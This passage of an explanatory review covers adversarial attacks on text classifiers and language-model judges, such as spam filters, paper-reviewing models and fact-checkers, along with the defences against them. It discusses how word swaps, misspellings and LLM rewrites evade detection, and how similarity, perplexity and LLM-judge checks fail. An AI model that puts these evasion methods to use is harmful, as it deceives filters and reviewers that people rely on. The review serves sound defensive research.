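| BERT-Attack | replaces words with others that fit the context | 13.6% | 0.983 | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible | 131% | 0.856 | 73% | 21% |

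The last rate can exceed 100% because Lin and colleagues divide the number of changes by the average length of the two versions.

The attack with the smallest edits was the easiest to spot. BERT-Attack changed nearly 19 times as much of each altered sentence, but readers who chose between the original and altered versions did no better than chance. A stray "&" in the middle of "conjunction" is obvious despite being a tiny edit, while a well-chosen replacement word can go unnoticed.

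The figures for picking the altered paper are less certain than they look. They must exclude readers who said they couldn't tell, because for four of the attacks, the share who couldn't tell and the share who picked the altered paper add up to more than 100%. With BERT-Attack, 72% couldn't tell, so the 50% figure for picking the altered paper is probably based on only eight or nine people's answers.

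A change that nobody notices can still alter the meaning. Lin and colleagues' example of BERT-Attack replaces "implicit relation discovery" with its opposite, "explicit relation discovery", in two character edits. A specialist would read this as a different claim about what the model does, although Lin and colleagues describe such replacements as preserving the meaning and the average BERTScore of 0.983 seems to support them. The example of TextFooler, the attack with the highest BERTScore, turns "the model" into "the paragon".

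Earlier human studies found the same problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite studies, including Morris and colleagues (2020) and Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023), which found that attacks on whole words fail to preserve meaning, even when the replacements must have similar embeddings. They also cite Hou and colleagues (2023), who reported that 56.5% of their own attacks changed the meaning. For this reason, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use only character edits.

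That choice protects meaning but makes the text less acceptable. Misspellings usually keep the meaning, but they are easy to see, at least for someone who is looking. Replaced words are harder to notice but often change the meaning. A spammer who needs buyers to understand the offer may prefer misspellings, while someone spreading false news would worry more about looking careless, so no single distance limit can suit both.

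### The same distance with different damage

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label each text that their synonym attack produced, for example as a positive or negative film review, and report whether it fully understood the text. The table gives the results for attacks on BERT with the smallest query budgets. The similarity column shows how close the embeddings of the original and altered texts are.

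| Texts | Words changed | Similarity | Correct label, original | Correct label, altered | Altered text fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 14.0% | 0.848 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News | 14.3% | 0.850 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 8.2% | 0.926 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| Long film reviews | 4.2% | 0.973 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

The altered short film reviews and news items are almost equally far from their originals by both measures, but they are damaged in different ways. Most of the altered news items kept their label, but fewer than one in six were fully understandable to GPT-4o. The film reviews were easier to understand but lost their label far more often.

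The labels probably explain much of this. The news labels are broad topics, and a report on a football match is still about sport even if several of its words are wrong. Whether a 20-word film review is positive or negative may depend on one adjective, which is the word an attacker has most reason to replace. A limit on the number of changed words would not account for this difference.

The damage doesn't grow in proportion to the number of edits either. HLA, another attack in the same comparison, changed 31.0% of the words in the short film reviews, and GPT-4o still labelled 60.6% of the reviews correctly. That is only about six percentage points lower than after the attack that changed 14% of the words, which had lowered accuracy by 25 points.

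The comprehension figures need some caution, because Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the unaltered texts GPT-4o fully understood. News summaries can be terse and full of names, so GPT-4o may have had trouble with some of the originals too.

### Limits that researchers use instead

Since edit distance is a poor guide, many researchers now use other measures, either alongside it or in its place.

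| Study | Texts | Conditions for an altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | captions, prompts and news | usually one or two changed characters; in some tests, no new English words |
| Bethany and colleagues | political claims | embedding similarity of at least 0.61; BERTScore of at least 0.77; one language model confirms the meaning and another the readability |
| Guo and colleagues | reviews and news | no fixed limits; the search favours texts with few changed words, high similarity, no new grammar errors and low perplexity |

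Guo and colleagues combine their measures into one quality score, which still depends mainly on a distance. Half the weight goes to keeping the number of changed words low, a quarter to embedding similarity, 15% to grammar and 10% to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also study language models that review scientific papers, but they rewrite only the abstracts. They require a BERTScore of at least 0.85 and allow perplexity to rise by at most 20%.

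### How similarity scores fail

Similarity scores can distinguish a good synonym from an unrelated word, which edit distance can't. But BERTScore, one such score, is an average over tokens, so a single change that ruins a long text has little effect on its score.

Suppose a changed word has a similarity of 0.5 to its closest match, and all other words match perfectly. One such change lowers the score of a six-word message to 0.92, but lowers the score of a 200-word abstract only to 0.9975. The attacker could change 60 words in the abstract before its score fell to 0.85. Real scores don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because changing a word also affects how the model represents the words around it. Still, an abstract would probably pass a similarity check easily after "improves" was changed to "worsens".

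The BERTScore scale can be misleading. Lin and colleagues calculated BERTScores for pairs of peer reviews written by people. Pairs about the same paper averaged 0.840, and pairs about different papers averaged 0.847. The scores apparently reflected the style that all reviews share. A much cruder measure, based on the words that two reviews have in common, separated the groups clearly, averaging 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different papers.

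On that scale, a limit of 0.85 would admit many pairs of unrelated reviews. The papers rewritten in the style of the Bible scored 0.856, barely more than reviews of different papers, although Lin and colleagues take this score as a sign that most of the meaning survived.

Limits from different studies are also hard to compare. Bethany and colleagues adjust their BERTScores for the score that unrelated sentences would get, which spreads the results over a wider range, so their limit of 0.77 may be stricter than an unadjusted limit of 0.85. Readers can tell how strict a limit is only if the study also reports how unrelated texts score.

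### How fluency scores fail

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ words, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to word $i$ given the words before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both calculate perplexity with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. If the model gives every word a chance of one in 200, the perplexity is 200. Garbled text has a high perplexity because the model gives its words a low probability.

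Low perplexity means that the wording is predictable, not that it is right. In Bethany and colleagues' study, the original claims had an average perplexity of 207, while the successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111. By this measure, the altered texts were more natural than the originals. A rule capping the rise in perplexity at 20% would barely restrain an attacker who rewrites texts with a language model.

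Perplexity is an average too, so padding can hide a garbled passage. Six words with a probability of one in 10,000 have a perplexity of 10,000 on their own. If the sender adds 100 ordinary words with a probability of one in 50, the perplexity of the whole text falls to about 67. The recipient still has to read the six garbled words, which may be the ones that contain the offer.

A grammar checker tests only grammar, so it misses even more. "Buy cheap bills now" is as grammatical as "buy cheap pills now". Guo and colleagues' attack increased the number of grammar errors in the news items by only 0.74%, yet GPT-4o understood these texts least. A checker may also count slang or an unusual product name as an error when the text's readers would not.

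Neither measure accounts for the payload. If the sender deletes "example.com", the rest of the message may well become more predictable and no less grammatical.

### How language models fail as judges

A researcher can ask a language model whether an altered message still offers the same product, which is a more direct test than measuring its distance from the original. Bethany and colleagues ask GPT-4o whether a rewritten claim still makes the same core assertion, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, whether it is grammatical and readable.

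GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it may be inclined to approve them. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the two similarity scores as independent checks. They set the limits for these scores using three people's ratings of 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. The raters agreed completely on readability, but their agreement on meaning was only 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people often disagree about whether two claims mean the same thing, no judge can agree with all of them.

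Nobody rated the final attack's rewrites, which are more likely to contain errors than the 200 test pairs. The attack produces up to ten rewrites of each claim and keeps the first one that passes the checks and fools the fact-checker. Suppose the checks wrongly approve 5% of bad rewrites. If all ten rewrites of a claim are bad, there is a 40% chance that the checks approve at least one, assuming their mistakes are independent. A check that works well on a random sample can therefore do much worse on texts an attack selected because they passed it.

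Judges also make obvious mistakes. In one of Tran's examples, the judge rated a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning as "What is the capital of France". Tran prints only the start of the rewrite, but probably no ending would make it the same question.

An attack can also fool the judge. Guo and colleagues' attack, for example, works against GPT-4o. If GPT-4o labels an altered film review differently from the original, either the review's verdict has changed or GPT-4o has made the kind of mistake the attack is meant to cause, and the label alone doesn't show which.

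Human readers avoid that problem, but their answers depend on the question. Chen and colleagues showed 21 readers six pairs of abstracts, one for each of their rewriting strategies, and asked whether both versions conveyed essentially the same core research content. The readers said yes 88.9% of the time. One strategy, overclaiming, exaggerates a paper's novelty and importance. An exaggerated abstract may well have the same core content, but it makes stronger claims about that content, so a reviewer who changes the score in response isn't necessarily making a mistake.

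### Whether an attack has to be imperceptible

Guo and colleagues write that adversarial texts must be imperceptible to humans, and many other researchers assume the same. The assumption comes from research on images, where invisible changes are easy to make. For text, "imperceptible" could mean that a reader who compares the original and altered texts sees no difference, or that a reader who sees only the altered text finds nothing wrong with it.

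Spammers don't need to pass the first test, because the recipient has never seen the ideal message and can't compare the altered one with it. Even the second test is stricter than necessary, since a recipient may notice that "pi11s" is misspelled and still click on the link. Spammers who sent noisy pictures of their advertisements evidently did not expect recipients to mistake them for ordinary email. Researchers who study only imperceptible changes leave out many of the attacks that a filter will face.

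Side-by-side comparisons have the same weakness, because a real reviewer would see only the submitted version. In Lin and colleagues' study, 88% of those who chose between the two versions of a paper recognised the one with stray punctuation. But Lin and colleagues expect a reader who doesn't suspect an attack to take such errors for ordinary typos.

Without some limit on the changes to a text, its correct label may change along with the classifier's output. The spam filter in the running example correctly lets "Thanks, meeting attached" through, because the message is no longer spam. Similarly, if an attack turns a negative film review into a positive one, the classifier is right to call it positive.

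Altering a text can change the label that people give it. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered film reviews, 50 short and 50 long. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the long reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. Bethany and colleagues' rewrites, which often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", may have a similar problem. Bethany and colleagues treat these additions as a matter of style, but a claim that something reportedly happened can be true when the claim that it happened is false, so a fact-checker that accepts the hedged version may be correct.

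So some limit is necessary, but nothing in the reply requires it to limit visible changes. The altered text must keep whatever makes the original label correct. This is fairly easy to state for spam. A message that still advertises the pills and links to the site is still spam, whether it differs from the ideal message by two words or by every word. A program can check the link, and a person can usually judge the offer in a few seconds.

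Reviews and news items have no link to check, so somebody has to read them, but a sample is enough to correct the headline figure. With the query budget that Guo and colleagues used for their volunteers, the attack changed BERT's classification of 93.6% of the short film reviews. If only 70.4% of those kept their original label for human readers, the attack succeeded on about 66% of the reviews. For the long reviews, the same correction lowers the success rate from 88.8% to about 80%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since the volunteers would probably have mislabelled a few of the unaltered reviews too.

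## What happens to defences built on a cost measure

Researchers can correct an attack's success rate afterwards by reading a sample of the altered texts, but a filter's owner has to decide in advance what a sender might do. Researchers usually rely on a cost measure to decide this. They test the filter against a sender whose changes must stay under a cost limit, train it against such a sender, or prove that no altered text within a certain distance of the original will get past it. If the measure is wrong, the filter may be easy to evade in ways that nobody tested, or it may block legitimate mail to stop messages that nobody would send.

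### Evaluation curves

Biggio and colleagues test a filter by drawing a curve. The horizontal axis shows the largest number of words that a simulated sender may change, and the vertical axis shows how much spam the filter still catches when the sender chooses the best changes within that limit. The curve starts at the ordinary detection rate and can only fall from there. A slower fall means the filter is harder to evade.

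With the Hotmail filters, for example, naive Bayes took more changes to evade than maximum entropy in the typical case and far more in the hardest case. Its curve would therefore fall later and have a much longer tail, which the average number of changes would not show.

The shape of the curve depends on which cost measure is on the horizontal axis. The filter in the running example catches the pill advertisement at an l1 budget of one unit and misses it at two. Under the equivalence-based cost, which assigns zero cost to misspellings, the filter misses it at a budget of zero. An owner who looked only at the l1 curve would think a sender with a budget of one unit could not evade the filter.

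### One feature for each equivalence class

Li and Vorobeychik propose two defences. The simpler one gives the filter one feature for each equivalence class instead of one for each word, and the feature is 1 if any member of the class occurs. Suppose "pills", "tablets" and "pi11s" share a feature with a weight of 3.0, and "cheap" and "ch3ap" share one with a weight of 1.5. Then "buy ch3ap pi11s now at example.com" scores 4.0, the same as the ideal message, so the sender has to delete words or add padding instead.

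Li and Vorobeychik report that filters trained this way were significantly harder to evade. However, mistakes in the classes now affect legitimate mail. If the rule about replacing two letters puts "bills" in the same class as "pills", the message "Your bills arrived" scores 1.0 and the filter blocks it.

Each word also has to belong to exactly one class, but groups of similarly spelled words can overlap. "Cheap" and "great" are both within two letters of "cheat", but they differ from each other by three. If all three words share a class, the filter can't distinguish "great" from "cheap". If they don't, the sender can still swap two words that are interchangeable under the rule but belong to different classes.

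### Training with the sender's response in mind

Ordinary training looks for weights that make few errors on past mail. Li and Vorobeychik's other defence looks for weights that make few errors after every spammer has responded to them. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others then choose their best replies. Li and Vorobeychik write the filter's problem as

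$$\min_w \; \alpha \sum_{\text{legitimate } x} \ell(-w \cdot x) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{spam } x} \ell\big(w \cdot F(x; w)\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

Here $F(x; w)$ is the text that the sender of $x$ would send if the filter had weights $w$. The penalty $\ell$ is zero if the filter is right by a clear margin, and otherwise grows with the size of the error. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much blocked legitimate mail matters compared with missed spam, and the last term is an l1 regulariser.

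The cost measure enters through $F$. If the lowest-cost evasion exceeds the cost budget, the sender sends the ideal message, and the filter can catch it. The filter therefore only has to push the cost of evasion above the budget, not make evasion impossible. If the measure is wrong, the training procedure can treat a filter as safe when it isn't. Suppose the budget is 5 and a message needs three synonym swaps to pass. Under l1 the swaps cost 6, so the training procedure treats the filter as safe against this sender. But if the sender loses nothing by swapping synonyms, the message will get through.

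Solving the problem is difficult because every change to the weights can change every sender's response. Li and Vorobeychik turn it into a large integer programme. To make the programme smaller, they group the spam into 100 clusters and model one sender for each. They also start with a short list of possible attacks, find the best filter against that list, and compute how the senders would respond to that filter. They then add those responses to the list and repeat the process until no new ones appear.

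In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik report that this method clearly outperformed a standard support vector machine and two versions of an earlier game-theoretic defence. It also outperformed a support vector machine with a regulariser that discourages large weights, which in theory suits an adversary with l1 costs. Even with the shortcuts, the method can handle only a few dozen words, which is a weakness by their own argument that a small vocabulary makes a filter easier to evade.

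### Retraining on simulated evasions

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) offers a method that works with thousands of words and any kind of classifier.

1. Train the filter on the original mail.
2. For each spam message, compute how its sender would respond to this filter.
3. Add the responses to the training data, labelled as spam, and train again.
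4. Stop when the training data already contain all the senders' responses.

In the experiments, the procedure took between 5 and 20 rounds to stop. At that point, the training data contain every sender's response to the final filter. The training loss therefore includes any loss from these responses, so the loss under attack can't be higher. Keeping the training loss low also limits the damage from evasion. The argument fails if someone removes some of the added messages to restore the original balance of spam and legitimate mail.

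It also fails if real senders find better evasions than the simulated ones. Li and colleagues simulated a sender who wants a low score and a low cost, where the cost rises exponentially with the straight-line distance between the word vectors of the original and altered messages. They trained three kinds of filter on the Enron collection, using the relative frequencies of 2,000 words. The ordinary filters did much worse when the simulated sender was willing to change a lot, while the retrained filters did about equally well however much the sender would change. With only 30 words, where a comparison was possible, retraining did nearly as well as the integer programme. Li and colleagues used images of handwritten digits instead of email to test whether retraining does harm when nobody attacks. The retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than the ordinary ones in that test.

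The distance is only a proxy for the sender's cost, so the owner may misjudge that cost. Li and colleagues retrained filters assuming the exponential cost, then tested them against a sender with a quadratic one, and the filters still held up well. This error is fairly mild, because both costs rise with the same distance and so rank altered texts in the same order. The costs differ only in how far the sender is willing to go. Li and colleagues also tried the equivalence-based cost, which changes the ranking, and concluded that the method is robust to a misjudged cost function.

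Li and colleagues then replaced the simulated sender with a model of how participants in the 2016 evasion experiment had behaved. A filter retrained on this model was significantly better than an ordinary one at catching the participants' actual submissions. The participants were also much less successful than the automated attacks, so the researchers think simulations probably overstate the risk in many settings. However, the model and the test both came from one experiment with ten emails, and the participants' pay depended on staying close to the original.

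### A price for each feature and direction

The retraining experiments mostly treat changing one word as equivalent to changing any other. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the cost depend on which feature is changed and in which direction. Their classifiers combine many decision trees, each of which sorts examples through a series of questions such as "does this post contain more than five hashtags?"

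For each feature, an expert judges how much it would cost the attacker to raise the value and, separately, to lower it. These judgements set the range within which the attacker can move each example. When the training algorithm considers a threshold for a question, it finds the examples an attacker could push across it and assigns each one to whichever side makes the threshold separate the classes less well. It then picks the threshold that separates the classes best under these assignments.

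For example, a threshold may classify six examples correctly, but if an attacker can push two of them across it, it classifies only four correctly under attack. A different threshold that misclassifies one example, but that the attacker can't push any example across, classifies five correctly with or without an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested this on links posted by Twitter spammers, using 25 features of the accounts and of the servers behind the links. Attackers can easily add hashtags, but moving their servers closer together is expensive. The table compares ordinary training, training with the same limit on changes to every feature, and training with different limits for different features. The last column gives the average cost of an evasion relative to ordinary training, using one of the paper's cost measures.

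| Training | Permitted change (share of a feature's range) | Accuracy | Legitimate links flagged | Relative cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 99.4% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Same limit for every feature | 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 8.0 |
| Same limit for every feature | 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 15.6 |
| Limits based on cost | 0 to 8% | 98.2% | 2.1% | 9.9 |
| Limits based on cost | 0 to 12% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 10.6 |
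| Limits based on cost | 0 to 32% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 3.4 |

The paper's headline figure is the 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion. Allowing a 10% change to every feature raised the cost further, but the classifier then flagged 12% of legitimate links, which few services could accept. Cost-based limits achieve much of the protection with far fewer false alarms.

The last row shows that a classifier can get worse when its owner overestimates the attacker. Widening the limits from 12% to 32% more than doubled the false alarms and cut the cost of evasion to about a third. A likely reason is that the wider limits let the assumed attacker move most examples across most thresholds, which leaves the algorithm little basis for choosing between them.

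### Treating the sender's costs as uncertain

Experts can only guess at a spammer's costs, but all these methods fix those costs before training. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) criticise the adversary-aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues for assuming that both sides know each other's costs and gains. They replace each unknown amount with a probability distribution.

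The filter's owner draws a possible set of costs, gains and beliefs for the sender, works out which alteration would then be best, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that turn the ideal message $x$ into the text $x'$ estimates the probability that the sender would make this change. When $x'$ arrives, the filter adds up all the ideal messages that could have led to it:

$$P(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_x P(x \to x')\, P(x \mid \text{spam}).$$

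It compares the result with the probability of $x'$ in legitimate mail, whose senders have no reason to disguise anything, and accounts for how common spam is and how much harm each kind of error does.

In the running example, the sender could keep "pills" and add three words, or delete "pills" and add one word. If each addition costs 1 and deleting "pills" costs $c$, the first option costs 3 and the second costs $c + 1$, so deleting "pills" costs less when $c$ is below 2. An owner who is certain that $c$ is 10 will rule out the possibility that "buy cheap now at example.com thanks" is an altered version of this advertisement. An owner who thinks $c$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 will estimate a 20% chance that the sender drops "pills", and will treat such messages with some suspicion.

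The distributions are still guesses, but a wrong guess about one cost no longer rules out an attack. But the method takes much more computation. If a sender could have added any 20 of the 200 different words in a message, there are more than $10^{27}$ possible originals, so the owner has to limit the attacks considered or approximate the sum. The owner also has to guess what the sender believes about the filter, which depends on what the sender thinks the owner believes. Naveiro and colleagues suggest ending this chain of guesses at the level where there is no more information to use.

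### Guarantees within an edit distance

All of these defences depend on predicting what the sender will do. A certificate instead guarantees that the filter's verdict will stay the same for every text within a certain distance of a given text, however the sender finds it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) showed how to obtain such a guarantee for edit distance and tested it on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang and colleagues) applied the method to text and extended the guarantee to more than two classes.

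The method wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote.

1. Delete each word of the message at random, with the same probability $p$, for example 90%.
2. Classify the fragment that is left.
3. Repeat this many times and return the verdict that gets the most votes.

Suppose the sender replaces one word. Random deletion removes that word in 90% of cases, leaving a fragment that the original message could equally have produced, so only the other 10% of votes can change. Similar reasoning applies to words that the sender inserts or deletes. After $r$ edits, random deletion hides every change with probability $p^r$, so at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes can change.

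Let $\mu$ be the winner's share of the vote and $\mu'$ the runner-up's. Each vote that moves from one to the other reduces the lead by two, so the verdict is safe as long as $\mu - \mu'$ is at least $2(1 - p^r)$. The largest $r$ that meets this condition is the certified radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\left(1 - \frac{\mu - \mu'}{2}\right) \right\rfloor.$$

If 98% of the fragments look like spam and 2% look legitimate, and $p$ is 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.52 and the radius is 6. Six edits can change at most 46.9% of the votes, so at least 51.1% would still be for spam. Seven edits could change 52.2%, so the message might pass.

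In practice the filter has to estimate the vote from a sample. CERT-ED used 1,000 fragments for the verdict and 4,000 for the radius, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. It also had to train the underlying classifier, RoBERTa, on fragments. The last column of the table gives the radius for a unanimous vote, which is the largest the formula allows at that deletion rate.

| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius (words) | Largest possible radius |
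|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam and legitimate email | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

For email, the typical certificate is already as large as the deletion rate allows, and a larger one would require deleting even more of each message. In the malware tests, deleting 99.5% of a program's bytes gave a median radius of 137 bytes and reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. Deleting 99.9% raised the median radius to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

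A spam filter can also enlarge the radius by giving up protection it doesn't need, since nobody tries to make legitimate mail look like spam. If the filter flags a message when only 10% of the fragments look like spam, the radius in the worked example rises from 6 to 20. This risks flagging more legitimate mail, but in the malware tests Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious programs from 137 to as much as 582 bytes in this way with no loss of accuracy.

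### When the distance covers the wrong texts

Every text within the radius counts as an attack under a certificate, including texts the sender could not use. In the running example, a radius of 6 around the six-word pill advertisement covers every message of six words or fewer. A filter with that certificate would have to flag "Thanks, meeting attached" and even an empty message, so it would be useless for short mail even though the guarantee would be mathematically sound.

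Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. "He hates cat" is one word edit from "He likes cat", so a sentiment classifier that certifies even one edit around the second sentence must misclassify the first. The film reviews in the table show the effect on real texts. They are as long as the emails and had the same deletion rate, but accuracy fell by five percentage points and the median radius was only 2. A single "not" can reverse a review, whereas a spam email usually contains many signs that it is spam.

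One remedy is to certify robustness only to synonym substitutions, as some earlier methods do. This excludes most of the harmful edits, but the guarantee does not hold if the sender inserts a word.

The opposite error, counting an easy change as a large one, leaves a filter exposed. A radius of 6 is less than 3% of the average email in the table, so a sender can exceed it with little effort by pasting in a paragraph of office mail or asking a language model to rephrase the offer. Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers, and the median for email is more than $10^{38}$. This count is a fair way to compare certificates with different shapes, but almost all of these texts are ones that no spammer would write, and they don't include the message with the pasted paragraph.

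Changing the unit of editing could bring some of these attacks within the radius. The method works with any division of the text, and in the malware setting it can treat a whole machine instruction as one unit. If a filter deleted whole sentences instead of words, a pasted paragraph of five sentences would count as five edits and might fall inside a radius of 6. But deleting 90% of the sentences would leave many emails with only one or two, which might be too few for the classifier to work accurately. A message with every sentence rephrased would still fall outside the radius.

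The filter could also replace known misspellings and synonyms with one standard form before the random deletions. Edits that this replacement undoes would then not count toward the radius. This combines a certificate with equivalence classes, so it would also have the problem with "bills".

### Attacks beyond the certified distance

A filter may still resist an attack that its certificate doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues tested their malware detector against six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of these changed programs far more than the certificate covers. The protected detector was the hardest to evade in four of the six tests. One attack, which previously had no known defence, succeeded 20 percentage points less often against it than against the ordinary detector.

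Huang and colleagues did the same with five attacks on text. The table gives the share of texts that the classifier still labelled correctly at a deletion rate of 90%.

| Attack | Email, unprotected | Email, CERT-ED | Film reviews, unprotected | Film reviews, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.2% | 94.8% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 36.2% | 95.5% | 8.0% | 54.0% |
| BERT-Attack (words that fit the context) | 54.6% | 94.7% | 9.2% | 55.3% |
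| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 80.2% | 94.3% | 30.0% | 49.9% |
| Clare (several kinds of word edit) | 92.1% | 95.2% | 50.3% | 82.3% |
| BAE-I (inserted words) | 94.8% | 94.9% | 28.1% | 71.1% |

The defence appears to protect email very well, though the test conditions somewhat favoured it. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. The protected filter classifies 100 fragments for every query, so an attack can make fewer queries in that time than it could against an unprotected filter. Every Clare attack on the longest news items ran out of time, but a spammer could let the attack run for longer.

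A defence with a broader guarantee doesn't always withstand attacks better. RanMASK, an earlier method, certifies only word substitutions, yet on short news items it withstood the Clare attack better than CERT-ED did, with 77.3% of texts still classified correctly compared with 67.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to CERT-ED's speed. It runs about three times faster, so the attack made more than twice as many queries against it.

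Training a classifier against one cost measure can make it harder or easier to evade under another. Chen and colleagues' Twitter classifier with limits of up to 12% became about six times harder to evade when they measured the attack by l1 or l2, although they had trained it with a different cost measure. But they also cite work by Kantchelian and colleagues, in which training tree classifiers against attacks that change few features made them weaker against attacks measured by l1 and l2. A filter's owner therefore has to test it against the attacks that its senders would use. For spam, these now include having a language model rewrite the whole message, which none of the five text attacks in the table does.
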